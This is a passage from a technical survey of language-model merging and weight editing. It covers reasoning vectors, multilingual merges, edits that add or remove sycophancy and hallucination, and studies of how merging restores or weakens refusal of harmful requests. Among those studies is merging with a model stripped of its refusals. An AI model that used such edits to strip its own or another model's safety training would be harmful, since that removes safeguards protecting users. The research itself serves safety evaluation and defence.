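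They tried every possible split of LLaMA 2 7B (32 layers) and Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) on translation, summarisation, stories and dialogue, with 500 inputs per task and ten outputs per input. They measured variety of wording as 1 minus the average word overlap among the ten outputs, and variety of content as the average distance between numerical representations of the outputs' meaning.

Variety of content was mostly between the two parent models' levels, moving from the base model's towards the aligned model's as i rose. Variety of wording exceeded both parents' at some splits, from 2 of 31 for LLaMA dialogue to 25 of 31 for LLaMA stories. In LLaMA, quality generally rose with i until it approached the aligned model's. Since the splits with the most varied wording were mainly the low and middle ones, some of that variety may be errors. Two halves that were never trained together could well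 produce odd word choices.

Sumita and colleagues also compared the merges with temperature sampling, which makes unlikely words more probable during generation. They measured, in thousandths, the area covered by each method's trade-offs. For LLaMA translation, the merges covered 43.8 for wording and 17.6 for content, while the better of the two parents with varying temperature covered 16.0 and 7.7. With Qwen, the merges covered more than temperature sampling for wording but only tied with the base model's temperature settings for content. The comparison favours merging a little because it includes 27 or 31 splits but only 11 temperatures.

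The Qwen baseline is also unusual because the aligned model produced worse translations and summaries than its own base model. All the models received plain text without the chat format that aligned models expect. The researchers measured quality only on translation and summarization, not on stories, where variety matters most.

Reversing the order, with the base's layers at the bottom and the aligned model's on top, made wording less varied at most splits. This shows that the layers' position matters, not just how many come from each model. The result only partly supports the hypothesis, which doesn't explain why a merge would exceed both parents.

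### Moving reasoning between models

Merging can also add a skill to a model that is already aligned. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, subtract one expert from another, as in the experiments on visual explanations:

v = θ_GRPO − θ_SFT

Both experts are Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One learned from worked solutions, and the other had further training with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and rewards those that beat the group's average. The difference between the two models' weights should contain what reinforcement learning added. The researchers added this difference at full strength to the official instruction-tuned model of the same size. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "prompt" means the added instruction "Think step by step".

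| Test | 1.5B: original | Vector | Vector and prompt | 7B: original | Vector | Vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

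With the prompt, the merged models beat both the original model and the GRPO expert on all four tests. But the original model was tested without the prompt, so the reported gain of 4.9 points on GSM8K combines the effects of the prompt and the vector. The vector alone added 2.6 points to the small model and 3.6 to the large one. These figures come from single runs, and the 2.2-point gain in code amounts to about four more of HumanEval's 164 problems solved.

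The low starting scores are a bigger worry. *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 63.0% on GSM8K for what should be the same 1.5B model, higher than the 55.3% that Zbeeb and colleagues report for the 7B model. Zbeeb and colleagues' test set-up may have marked many correct answers wrong because of their format. If so, the vector could have raised scores by teaching the expected format, which seems a more likely explanation for the jump from 6.7% to 16.9% on BBH than a sudden gain in reasoning.

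Subtracting the vector lowered the 1.5B model's GSM8K score from 45.1% to 33.4%. Zbeeb and colleagues take this as evidence that the vector carries reasoning ability, but subtracting an unrelated vector of the same length might do similar damage, and they did not test one. Varying the coefficient did give sensible results. With the prompt, accuracy was highest at a coefficient of 1 (50.0%), compared with 47.2% at 0.5 and 48.1% at 1.5.

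### Shortening the reasoning

Zbeeb and colleagues also don't report the length of the answers, so their gains might require more text per question. A developer who wants shorter answers could average a model that reasons at length with a sibling that answers briefly. The merged model would then need to do better than simply sending some questions to each parent.

Suppose the long-reasoning model uses 4,000 tokens per question and gets 80% right, while the short-answer model uses 400 tokens and gets 50% right. Sending each question to one of the two at random, with equal probability, would average 2,200 tokens and 65% accuracy. A merge that also averages 2,200 tokens is worth having only if it gets more than 65% right. Reporting length and accuracy separately for easy and hard questions would also help, because a merge can greatly shorten its output by stopping early on hard questions without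 solving them.

### Pulling a self-taught model back

Yuan and colleagues used merging to fix a side effect of self-improvement training, in which a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program discards those with wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. Repeating this raised scores, at least at first, on problems like those in training, but lowered them on other maths tests.

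Their remedy is to merge the model with the original after every round, using a coefficient of one half. If δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are the changes made in three successive rounds, the model after the third merge is

θ₀ + δ₃/2 + δ₂/4 + δ₁/8

The researchers also apply DARE to each change. Apart from the noise this adds, the merged model cannot move further from the original than the largest single round would take it, however many rounds there are. This limit alone could explain much of the benefit.

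Over three rounds with three small models, the merged versions did best on the training topics and generally kept their scores on two other tests. The other methods, which added or mixed in data from earlier rounds, began to decline in the first or second round. In one exception, self-training raised a 0.5B model from 12.8% to 62.9% on MAWPS, a set of maths word problems, and merging slightly reduced that gain.

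Yuan and colleagues also tried the method on a student model that learned from a stronger model's solutions. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Test | Original | After training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (used in training) | 3.6% | 49.2% | 38.8% |
| MATH (used in training) | 3.6% | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| MAWPS (new) | 64.1% | 55.1% | 76.6% |
| SAT maths (new) | 25.0% | 18.8% | 28.1% |

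The merge beat both parents on three tests and landed between them on GSM8K, where it lost over 10 points of the student's gain from fine-tuning. The MAWPS result is the most convincing. The SAT scores are all consistent with a test of only 32 questions, on which 28.1% would be one more correct answer than 25.0%. With Qwen2.5 1.5B as the student, the merge beat both parents on GSM8K (71.6%, against 63.0% and 54.4%) and landed between them on MATH, but the original model was still best on MAWPS.

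The paper's explanation is that self-training changed the middle layers most, although removing weights from the early and late layers would do the most harm to reasoning. But merging with a coefficient of one half halves the changes in every layer, so it doesn't correct this mismatch. A smaller learning rate or earlier stopping might have had the same effect as merging.

### Mathematics in other languages

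A model that is good at maths in English often does badly in languages in which it is less fluent. One remedy is to merge it with a model tuned for the target language. Crisostomi did this with versions of Mistral-7B, using an evolutionary search to set the merging coefficients. The merged models beat both parents by 10–20% on translated GSM8K questions, whereas standard merges often scored below the parents. Answers counted only if they were correct and in the target language, so some of the gain may come from combining one parent's arithmetic with the other's tendency to answer in that language, which is what a user would want. On translated science questions, a single merge for several languages beat the separate language models by 4–19%.

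*Merge and Conquer* (2026) merges instruction-tuned models with base models trained further on a target language. Giving the language-trained model a larger share tended to improve the merged model's ability in that language but make it worse at following instructions. Shares from 0.5 to just below 1 usually worked well, but the best share and the best merging rule both varied between languages. For example, plain linear merging came last for Basque, the language with the least training data.

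*Enhancing Multilingual Reasoning via Steerable Model Merging* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) connects a multilingual encoder to an English maths model without merging their parameters, despite its title. The encoder processes the question, and a small network converts its output into a form the maths model can use. The maths model receives this alongside the original question. A gate sets the mix separately for each question by multiplying the two inputs by learned weights between 0 and 2.

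When the researchers set the weights by hand, a low weight on the encoder worked best for English questions and a high one for Swahili. Learned weights gave an average accuracy of 60.0% over ten languages, compared with 57.0% for fixed weights and 38.3% for the maths model alone. Compared with the maths model, learned weights raised accuracy in Swahili from 6.8% to 58.8% but lowered it slightly in English, from 68.8% to 68.0%.

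Judging by the published examples, the learned weights seem to vary less than the hand-set ones. The ratio of the encoder's weight to the maths model's was 1.06 for a Swahili question, 1.05 for a Chinese one and 0.97 for a French one. The gate clearly helps, but three examples are too few to show that it helps by giving each language its own mix. For true parameter merges, the practical lesson is to tune the coefficient on held-out questions in each language.

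### Soups of differently aligned models

The parents in a merge can also share their training data and differ only in the alignment method. Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (*Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, 2025) tested this on a 12-billion-parameter Polish model, which they trained with DPO and two related methods, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than pairs. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term and needs no frozen copy of the starting model.

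They merged the results in pairs, once with a plain average and once with SLERP on the task vectors, and repeated everything three times. A larger language model judged whether the answers to 181 prompts were at least as good as human-written ones. The table shows each equal merge's score minus the mean score of its two parents, in percentage points.

| Pair | Rule | Factual accuracy | Conciseness | Proactivity | Safety |
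|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO and DPO | Average | −2.9 | −11.4 | −19.8 | −1.5 |
| ORPO and DPO | SLERP | +1.7 | +1.6 | +4.0 | +0.5 |
| ORPO and KTO | Average | −1.3 | −1.7 | +6.8 | −0.6 |
| ORPO and KTO | SLERP | +1.6 | −3.1 | +12.6 | −0.5 |
| DPO and KTO | Average | −2.9 | −6.3 | −22.2 | −0.4 |
| DPO and KTO | SLERP | −2.5 | +8.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |

Motyka and colleagues report that scores often changed almost linearly from one parent to the other, so most merges scored between their parents. The SLERP merge of ORPO and KTO scored higher overall than its better parent, mainly because of gains in proactivity. None of the merges became markedly less safe.

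The researchers also merged pairs of models trained with the same method, which gives a rough estimate of the noise. Those merges differed from their parents' mean by −1.9 to +3.1 points on factual accuracy and by −9.3 to +8.0 on proactivity. Compared with this noise, merging models trained with different methods had no clear effect on factual accuracy, and its 12.6-point gain in proactivity is only modestly larger. The losses of about 20 points from plain averaging are much harder to attribute to noise.

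Plain averaging shrinks the combined update and SLERP doesn't, which may explain SLERP's advantage. Scaling up the plain average would be an easy way to test this.

At first, SLERP produced models that didn't work at all. Motyka and colleagues fixed this by using plain averaging for the normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network. They suspect the failure came from these layers' direct effect on the rest of the network. A simpler possibility is division by zero. SLERP divides by the sine of the angle between the two task vectors, but alignment left most normalisation weights unchanged, so both vectors are zero there and the angle is undefined. Merging software can avoid the problem by switching to plain averaging whenever the vectors are zero or nearly parallel.

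## Adding, weakening and protecting traits of conduct

Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making up facts can spoil an explanation on any subject. Task arithmetic can strengthen such a trait by adding its direction to the model's weights, or weaken it by subtracting that direction, as in the earlier experiment that made GPT-2 less toxic. Finding the direction usually requires training an expert that has the trait, so a developer who wants a less sycophantic model must first train a very sycophantic one. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini et al., 2026) avoids this training by computing the direction from the model's own activations.

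### From activations to a weight change

The method has five steps.

1. Collect contrasting answers. For each trait there are 20 questions, five system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. The model answers every combination ten times, which gives 1,000 answers on each side. A second language model scores them, and the researchers discard answers that are incoherent or don't match their prompt.
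2. Average the activations. The researchers run the model over the remaining answers and average the output of a chosen module, first within each answer and then across answers. This gives s₊ for the trait and s₋ for its opposite.
3. Take the difference, s = s₊ − s₋, and scale it to length 1. Call the result s̄.
4. Turn s̄ into a weight change. The singular value decomposition splits the module's weight matrix W into input directions vᵢ with strengths σᵢ. With μ as the module's average input, the change is

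   Δ = s̄qᵀ, where q = Σᵢ sign(μᵀvᵢ) σᵢvᵢ

5. Scale and apply it. W + αΔ strengthens the trait, and W − αΔ weakens it.

The matrix Δ has rank one because it is the product of two vectors. For any input x, the edit changes the module's output by α(qᵀx)s̄, which lies along s̄. The signs in q ensure that qᵀμ is never negative, so adding the edit never moves the output for the average input away from the trait.

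Suppose W has two input directions with strengths 2 and 1, and the average input is (0.5, −0.2) along them. Then q = (2, −1) and qᵀμ = 1.2, so a coefficient of 0.05 moves the output by 0.06 towards the trait. But for the input (−0.1, 0.3), qᵀx = −0.5, so the same edit moves the output by 0.025 away from the trait. Ordinary activation steering adds the same vector for every input. When Perin and colleagues applied both methods at the same layer and module, the weight edit gave a better trade-off between the trait and general knowledge. This may be because the weight edit depends on the input, but they didn't isolate its effect.

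The norm-matching property makes α easy to interpret:

‖Δ‖ = ‖W‖

Here the norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The equality holds because s̄ has length 1 and q has length √(Σσᵢ²), which equals ‖W‖. A coefficient of 0.05 therefore changes each edited matrix by 5% of its own norm.

The linearity property concerns combinations of traits:

βΔ(s̄₁) + γΔ(s̄₂) = Δ(βs̄₁ + γs̄₂)

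Adding two edits gives exactly the same weights as one edit built from the sum of the two directions, but only if both edits use the same average input μ. In practice, each trait has its own μ. The equivalence also concerns only the weights of one module, and later layers can still respond nonlinearly to the sum.

### Sycophancy and hallucination

Perin and colleagues edited the attention output matrices in a band of middle and later layers, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.05. They compared the result with two methods that need fine-tuning. The first is an ordinary task vector from an expert trained on answers that show the trait. The second, contrastive weight steering, builds its update from two fine-tuning runs, one on answers that show the trait and one on answers that don't.

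Each cell in the table gives the trait score, then accuracy on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and GSM8K (school maths problems). A language model scored the traits from 0 to 100. The rows for subtraction used system prompts with instructions to show the trait, so the unedited models score high there.

| Edit | Unedited | Training-free | Task vector | Contrastive weight steering |
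|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, add sycophancy | 3.60, 68.26, 77.10 | 94.64, 68.21, 74.53 | 89.55, 65.88, 75.97 | 87.13, 67.87, 77.41 |
| Llama 3.1, add hallucination | 17.03, 68.26, 77.10 | 98.55, 68.11, 73.39 | 94.54, 65.75, 76.42 | 99.09, 63.26, 36.09 |
| Qwen 2.5, add sycophancy | 4.35, 71.83, 78.54 | 89.78, 71.81, 77.48 | 60.13, 71.61, 78.17 | 91.02, 71.74, 63.84 |
| Qwen 2.5, add hallucination | 11.46, 71.83, 78.54 | 99.80, 70.70, 74.15 | 73.98, 71.45, 79.53 | 99.96, 71.35, 63.76 |
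| Llama 3.1, subtract sycophancy | 92.06, 68.26, 77.10 | 14.62, 68.42, 77.03 | 32.29, 66.96, 76.72 | 24.91, 68.01, 77.63 |
| Llama 3.1, subtract hallucination | 97.53, 68.26, 77.10 | 1.85, 68.47, 78.54 | 26.02, 67.36, 75.59 | 3.26, 64.21, 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5, subtract sycophancy | 64.72, 71.83, 78.54 | 3.14, 71.68, 78.70 | 10.48, 71.73, 79.76 | 5.79, 71.41, 80.43 |
| Qwen 2.5, subtract hallucination | 79.94, 71.83, 78.54 | 0.14, 69.73, 72.63 | 33.66, 71.88, 76.72 | 0.00, 71.44, 74.60 |

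Contrastive weight steering and the training-free edit both almost eliminated hallucination in Llama, with scores of 3.26 and 1.85. But contrastive weight steering also cut GSM8K accuracy from 77.10% to 0.30%, or about four of the test's 1,319 problems. This is the worst result in the table, and the trait scores alone don't show it. With the training-free edit, accuracy was 78.54%.

The same model's MMLU score fell by only four points, so the model probably kept most of its knowledge. MMLU only requires picking an option, while GSM8K requires a written solution. A model steered strongly away from making things up might refuse to write one, or write it badly. This model's answers to the hallucination questions also scored only 65 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 91 for the training-free edit. Perin and colleagues don't explain the collapse, so this explanation is a guess.

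The choice of settings may also have contributed. For each method, the researchers picked the setting that added the most of a trait while keeping coherence at 70 or above, then reversed its sign for subtraction. In Llama, adding hallucination at the chosen setting had already lowered the GSM8K score to 36.09%. A smaller coefficient might have suppressed hallucination while lowering the score much less. Plain task vectors may also look weaker than they are, because the researchers describe a search over settings for every other method but not for them.

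The training-free edit also lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by 5.91 points and its MMLU score by 2.10 when subtracting hallucination, and contrastive weight steering did better on all three measures in that test. But the training-free edit never failed badly in these eight tests, whereas Steer2Edit, another method for turning steering vectors into weight changes, did when it subtracted hallucination from Qwen. MMLU fell to 24.11%, about what guessing among four options would give, and GSM8K fell to 0.80%.

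### How much ordinary behaviour changes

The trait scores that dropped sharply measure how well a model resists an instruction to flatter or make things up, which few users give. Perin and colleagues also tested the models on questions from users who state their own opinions. Subtracting sycophancy from Llama lowered its sycophancy score from 95.25 to 92.09 on questions about language-processing research, from 91.16 to 88.24 on philosophy and from 83.48 to 75.31 on politics. On Qwen, the politics score didn't improve.

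Hallucination shows a similar gap. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, subtracting the trait raised accuracy from 37.58% to 39.17% for Llama and from 47.98% to 52.75% for Qwen. These are real improvements, but the drop from 97.53 to 1.85 did not fully carry over to everyday questions.

The edits also affect each other's target traits. Subtracting hallucination lowered Llama's sycophancy score from 92.06 to 50.57 and Qwen's from 64.72 to 6.61. The hallucination and sycophancy directions may overlap, or subtracting either one may make the model less likely to follow a bad system prompt.

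Subtracting both directions from Llama brought hallucination to 1.87 and sycophancy to 2.25, with GSM8K accuracy at 80.36%. These scores are consistent with linearity, but coherence on the sycophancy questions fell to 62, from 90 with the sycophancy edit alone. Fine-tuned task vectors combined less well. Subtracting the hallucination, sycophancy and malice vectors together left hallucination at 44.71 and cut GSM8K accuracy to 32.90%, whereas subtracting the hallucination vector alone had brought hallucination down to 26.02.

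The same method can add harmless traits. It raised the humour score from 0.05 to 79.16 in Llama and from 0.00 to 88.39 in Qwen, and changed MMLU and GSM8K scores by less than half a point.

### Graded control of style

A humour score of 79 may be far more than a reader wants. For length, vocabulary or tone, the useful question is whether a coefficient can set a chosen level. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, fine-tuned pairs of Qwen2.5-3B models on answers in opposite styles and subtracted one from the other:

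σ = θ₊ − θ₋

θ(λ) = θ₋ + λσ

The first model might be verbose and the second concise. Coefficients between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two, and coefficients outside that range exaggerate a style beyond anything in the training data. The researchers tested coefficients from −0.5 to 1.5 on five attributes: length, vocabulary difficulty, sentence complexity, sentiment and politeness.

In one example, the models were asked for two adjectives to describe a teacher. The model trained on easy vocabulary averaged 1.60 syllables per word, and the one trained on hard vocabulary averaged 1.94. Merged models averaged 1.12, 1.76 and 2.31. The simplest answer described a good teacher as "smart and caring", while the most elaborate described an "exemplary pedagogue" with "erudition".

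Wang and colleagues measured control by how closely each style score followed a straight line as the coefficient changed. The average error, multiplied by 100, was 0.73 for merging and 0.67 for averaging the two models' activations at every layer, which requires running both models. It was 1.28 for training a new model on a mixture of the two datasets for each level, and 2.20 for averaging only the two models' output probabilities.

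Merging's lead over mixed training comes from the maths and coding tasks. On ordinary chat, mixed training had the lower error, 0.53 compared with 0.94. But averages can fall on a straight line even when few individual answers are close to the average. For example, a model trained on half concise and half verbose answers might produce some of each and few of medium length.

Style vectors also transferred to the official instruction-tuned version of the model, which had its own style. Vectors learned from chat also worked on maths questions, but with only 29–44% of the effect measured in the original experiments. Wang and colleagues found no sudden collapse in answer quality, but correctness varied with style. On coding problems, answers of moderate length passed the most tests.

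When two style vectors were added, each style score changed roughly in proportion to both coefficients. However, the main results show the combinations with the least interaction, and even in these the length coefficient affected sentence complexity. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) reports similar mixtures, such as "pessimistic + poetic", using directions that need no fine-tuning.

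### Safety restored and safety lost

None of these style or trait experiments measured whether the edited models still refused harmful requests. Perin and colleagues warn that even benign edits may weaken safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken it. For example, a medical assistant trained on real doctor-patient conversations may start answering requests that the original model refused.

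Farn, Su and colleagues tested a simple remedy in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024, published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025). They merged the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from, keeping only a fraction λ of the fine-tuned model's task vector. This requires no safety data or further training. The team trained Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use, with three runs of each. They tested safety with two sets of harmful instructions and used a classifier to identify harmful answers. One set, HEx-PHI, has 330 instructions, ranging from malware to tailored financial advice.

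Other studies found that merging makes models less safe. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined aligned models with public maths and code models, and tested them on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered in both studies. The first four rows use linear merging and the rest use task arithmetic. The tests and judges differ, so figures are comparable only within a row.

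| Merge | Aligned model | Expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with its own reasoning expert (Farn and colleagues) | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 with its own medical expert | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 with its own code expert | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3 with its own tool-use expert | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 with a public maths model (Ma, Liu and colleagues) | 21.5 | 42.0 | 26.5 |
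| Llama 3 with a public code model | 21.5 | 61.3 | 38.0 |
| Mistral 7B with a public maths model | 54.8 | 46.0 | 55.8 |

In all six Llama rows, the merged model is safer than the expert but less safe than the aligned model. Farn and colleagues start from the expert and so see safety restored, while Ma, Liu and colleagues start from the aligned model and see it lost. Hu and colleagues saw the same kind of loss when they moved instruction-tuned models back towards pretrained ones to improve calibration.

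The choice of base also matters. In the first four rows, the aligned model is the base, so the merge keeps its safety training at full strength and scales down only the expert's changes. Ma, Liu and colleagues treat the aligned model as another fine-tuned version of the pretrained model, so its safety training is part of a task vector and a coefficient below 1 weakens it. This does not explain the Mistral result, because the merge was slightly worse than both parents, and the figure rose to 62.0% with TIES.

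The restored models also did well on the tasks they were trained for. Merging raised Llama's reasoning accuracy from 67.8% to 69.2% and its code score from 74.2% to 75.3%. Across three models and four tasks, the merged model gave fewer harmful answers on HEx-PHI than the expert in 10 of 12 cases and had a better task score in 9. Both safety exceptions involved tool use, where fine-tuning had done almost no harm to safety.

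By contrast, the maths merge in the study by Ma, Liu and colleagues became less safe without improving at maths. The task-arithmetic merge solved 54.6% of GSM8K problems, compared with 81.1% for the aligned Llama model and 79.0% for the maths model.

### What decides the outcome

The strength of the original safety training seems to matter a lot. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merges from three aligned models, using four merging rules and five coefficients. They added either a harmless maths expert or a model with its tendency to refuse removed. Before merging, Qwen2.5 7B answered 20% of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B 17% and Mistral 7B 48%.

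Adding a maths expert never made Qwen or Llama less safe on this test, and their rates of unsafe responses fell to as low as 9% for Qwen and 7% for Llama. Most of that improvement was a scoring artefact involving requests for copyrighted text. In Mistral, the weakest of the three, a maths expert raised the rate above 50%, about as much as adding the model without refusals did. Results from the four merging rules differed by no more than 3.5 percentage points. These figures are for plain requests, and some merged models that refused them were still easy to manipulate with adversarial prompts.

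The merging rule mattered more in an experiment by Kozodoi and colleagues, where only one of the five experts had learned to refuse harmful requests. When each expert stopped training at its lowest validation loss, the largest merged model refused 25.5% of harmful requests under plain averaging, 42.0% under task arithmetic and 53.5% under TIES. The low rate for averaging is consistent with the dilution expected from averaging five experts. Kozodoi and colleagues report no refusal rates for the unmerged models, so the results only allow a comparison between merging rules.

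More selective merges can protect safety, but they sometimes lose much of the new skill. LED-Merging uses gradients to find the weights that matter most in both the base model and each expert, and leaves out those important to several experts. It reduced the Mistral merge's rate of harmful answers to 16.0%, but that merge scored only 50.3% on GSM8K, compared with 50.2% for the aligned model and 75.4% for the maths expert. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers, between 28 and 34 depending on the model, and reports better safety with little loss on maths and medical questions.

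For a single fine-tuned model, the coefficient λ may matter more than any of these refinements. Farn and colleagues' medical expert answered 4.1% of the HEx-PHI requests after linear merging but 24.3% after SLERP. The two rules barely differ at the same coefficient, so the gap probably came from using different coefficients. The researchers chose λ separately for each rule, based on the merged model's score on the medical task. SLERP's score was slightly higher, 0.579 compared with 0.574. A developer who also measured harmful answers while choosing λ could have given up that small gain and avoided most of them.

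## Predicting, detecting and repairing damage to performance

Merging two models that solve most school maths problems can produce one that solves few or none. In their study of merge collapse, Lee and colleagues combined the maths and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which solve 84.4% and 81.8% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. They averaged the two task vectors and added the result to the base model. The merged model solved 22.0% of the problems when they added half of the average, and none when they added all of it.

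The scores in the table are percentages. MATH is a set of 500 harder competition problems, and HumanEval and MBPP test coding. The mean covers GSM8K and five multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Mean of six tests | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.0 | 82.8 | 38.2 | 56.7 | 63.8 |
| Maths expert | 61.5 | 84.4 | 53.6 | 34.1 | 56.2 |
| Coding expert | 64.8 | 81.8 | 41.4 | 59.8 | 68.4 |
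| Average, half strength | 49.5 | 22.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 27.4 |
| TIES, half strength | 61.1 | 67.2 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 43.0 |
| PRISM (a repair method) | 67.8 | 81.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 | 62.8 |

Much of this damage would not have shown up on multiple-choice tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the half-strength average's score fell only from 51.4% to 47.0%. It solved nothing on a stricter set of coding tests, where the broken merges produced runs of zeros, empty code blocks or repeated pieces of the prompt.

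At half strength, TIES preserved performance much better than averaging (task arithmetic), but at full strength it also solved no GSM8K problems. Its update was 80% as long as the one from averaging, which explains part of its advantage. Task arithmetic scored a mean of 63.4% on the six tests at three-tenths strength and 49.5% at half strength, so shrinking its half-strength update by a fifth to match the length of the TIES update would probably still leave it behind TIES.

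### Interference as variance

Lee and colleagues wanted a warning that needs only the weights. For one weight, let τ₁, …, τ_K be the changes that K experts made to it. Then

P = (τ₁² + … + τ_K²)/K

S = [(τ₁ + … + τ_K)/K]²

I = P − S

For each weight, the total power P is the mean squared change across the task vectors, and the signal power S is the square of the average change. The measure of interference is I = P − S, the power that averaging removes, which equals the variance of the task vectors at that weight.

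In the earlier example comparing merging rules, the experts changed the first entry by 0.4 and −0.3. The mean change is 0.05, so S is 0.0025. The mean square is (0.16 + 0.09)/2 = 0.125, and subtracting S gives a variance of 0.1225. Averaging therefore removes 98% of the squared change.

An entry can have variance even when the experts don't conflict. One expert changed the third entry by 0.5 and the other left it unchanged, which gives a variance of 0.0625. Lee and colleagues therefore split interference into cancellation, where experts change an entry in opposite directions, and dispersion, which covers the rest. By their formula, cancellation accounts for 0.09 of the first entry's 0.1225 interference and none of the third's.

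### The interference score

To turn variance into a warning, suppose that each expert's change is a shared signal plus its own independent noise, with variance v. The average of K experts then has noise with variance v/K. Multiplying the average by a coefficient c gives noise with a standard deviation of c√(v/K). The true v is unknown, so the score uses the measured interference instead:

score = c√(Ī/K)

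Here Ī is the mean interference over the MLP weights, the feed-forward part of each layer. Because c multiplies the average of the K task vectors, each expert's merge coefficient is λ = c/K, and the score can also be written as λ√(KĪ). Lee and colleagues set c to 1/K by default, so with two experts each task vector is scaled by 1/4.

For the maths and coding merge, Ī is about 0.000144. Dividing by 2, taking the square root and multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.00425, more than twice the warning threshold of 0.0019. Computing the weight statistics for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes on a CPU.

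Before averaging, Lee and colleagues usually shrink every task vector to the length of the shortest, which affects how to read the scores. When they added the instruction-tuned Qwen model to the maths and coding pair, the score dropped to 0.00004 and the merge became harmless. The added model's update is very short and, judging by the scores, the rule shrank the other two more than fiftyfold to match it. A merge like this is safe largely because it contains so little of the experts, not because the third expert settled any conflict.

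### How well the score predicts collapse

The main evidence comes from 22 merges across four model families, each combining two to eight experts. Lee and colleagues count a merge as destructive if its perplexity exceeds 100 or its mean across six tests is more than 10 points below the base model's. Seven merges were destructive. The score flagged five of them and none of the other 15.

They had chosen the threshold after measuring nine of these merges, so the 14 predictions they made before evaluating any more merges are the fairer test. Twelve were correct, whereas always predicting "harmless" would have got nine right. The score flagged three of the five new collapses and gave no false alarms.

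The most convincing of the three is a pair the researchers built themselves. They continued pretraining one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the pair scored 0.0007, and the merge averaged 55.4%, close to the base model's 56.1%. They then trained both copies further at a higher learning rate. The score rose to 0.0052, and the merge's average fell to 35.8%, as predicted.

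Still, all seven destructive merges came from the Qwen2.5 family, and four of the five the score flagged combine a maths or reasoning model with Qwen's coding model. No evaluated merge scored between 0.0007 and 0.0042, so the choice of threshold within that gap is nearly arbitrary. The score is also in units of weight size, so a model with larger or smaller weights might need a different threshold.

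### The two collapses it missed

One missed merge combined Qwen's coding model with its instruction-tuned version. It averaged 39.3% on the six tests, against 68.1% for the base, but scored only 0.0002. The other combined the maths model with a finance model, averaged 37.0% and scored 0.0007.

The score misses such cases because variance excludes changes that the experts share. If two experts both change a weight by 0.4, the variance is zero, however harmful the change. Total power and signal power include this shared change, and replacing Ī in the score with either one separates all 22 outcomes perfectly. The table gives the probability that each measure ranks a randomly chosen destructive merge above a randomly chosen harmless one, where chance is 0.5.

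| Measure taken before merging | Probability of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| Total power | 1.00 |
| Signal power | 1.00 |
| Interference | 0.98 |
| Share of interference due to cancellation | 0.25 |
| Share of power that averaging removes | 0.08 |

The simplest interpretation is that collapse depends on how far a merge moves the weights, and that measuring disagreement between the experts improves the prediction little. Lee and colleagues kept interference as their score because they also use it in their repair method. Total power looks better for predicting collapse alone, although they tried it only after they knew the outcomes.

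The merge of the two coding models also suggests that some of these failures may be wrongly called "interference". The two experts are nearly identical, so their average update is almost the same as the coding expert's own, and adding half of it to the base puts the merge about halfway between the base and that expert. The base averages 68.1% and the coding expert 64.8%, but the merge averages only 39.3%. Two tasks competing for the same weights cannot explain this drop, which looks like a loss barrier between the base model and a single expert whose weights are very far from it.

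Part of the barrier may arise because Lee and colleagues merged only the MLP weights and left the attention weights at their base values. The merged model therefore combined half of the expert's MLP changes with attention layers that had none of the expert's training. They give no result for a plain average that also merges attention, so it is unclear how much that would help.

### Why sign conflict failed as a warning

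TIES assumes that opposite signs are a major source of damage, but in this study merges with more cancellation between opposite signs were less likely to collapse.

The reason seems to be that these measures don't account for the size of the updates. Two unrelated task vectors disagree in sign on about half of their entries, whether the changes are large or negligible. The maths and coding experts disagreed on only 42%, but their updates were huge. By contrast, Lee and colleagues merged two to eight briefly fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The share of interference due to cancellation rose from 0.34 to 0.70 as they added experts, yet every merge stayed within a point of the base. With eight experts and c = 1/8, each update was added at 1/64 of its strength, so conflicts between updates could have little effect.

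Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) also found sign conflict uninformative in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. They merged every pair of eight Qwen2.5-3B experts, each fine-tuned on one language-understanding task. Neither the share of opposite signs nor the cosine similarity of the task vectors had a statistically significant correlation with the performance loss from merging under the five merging rules tested.

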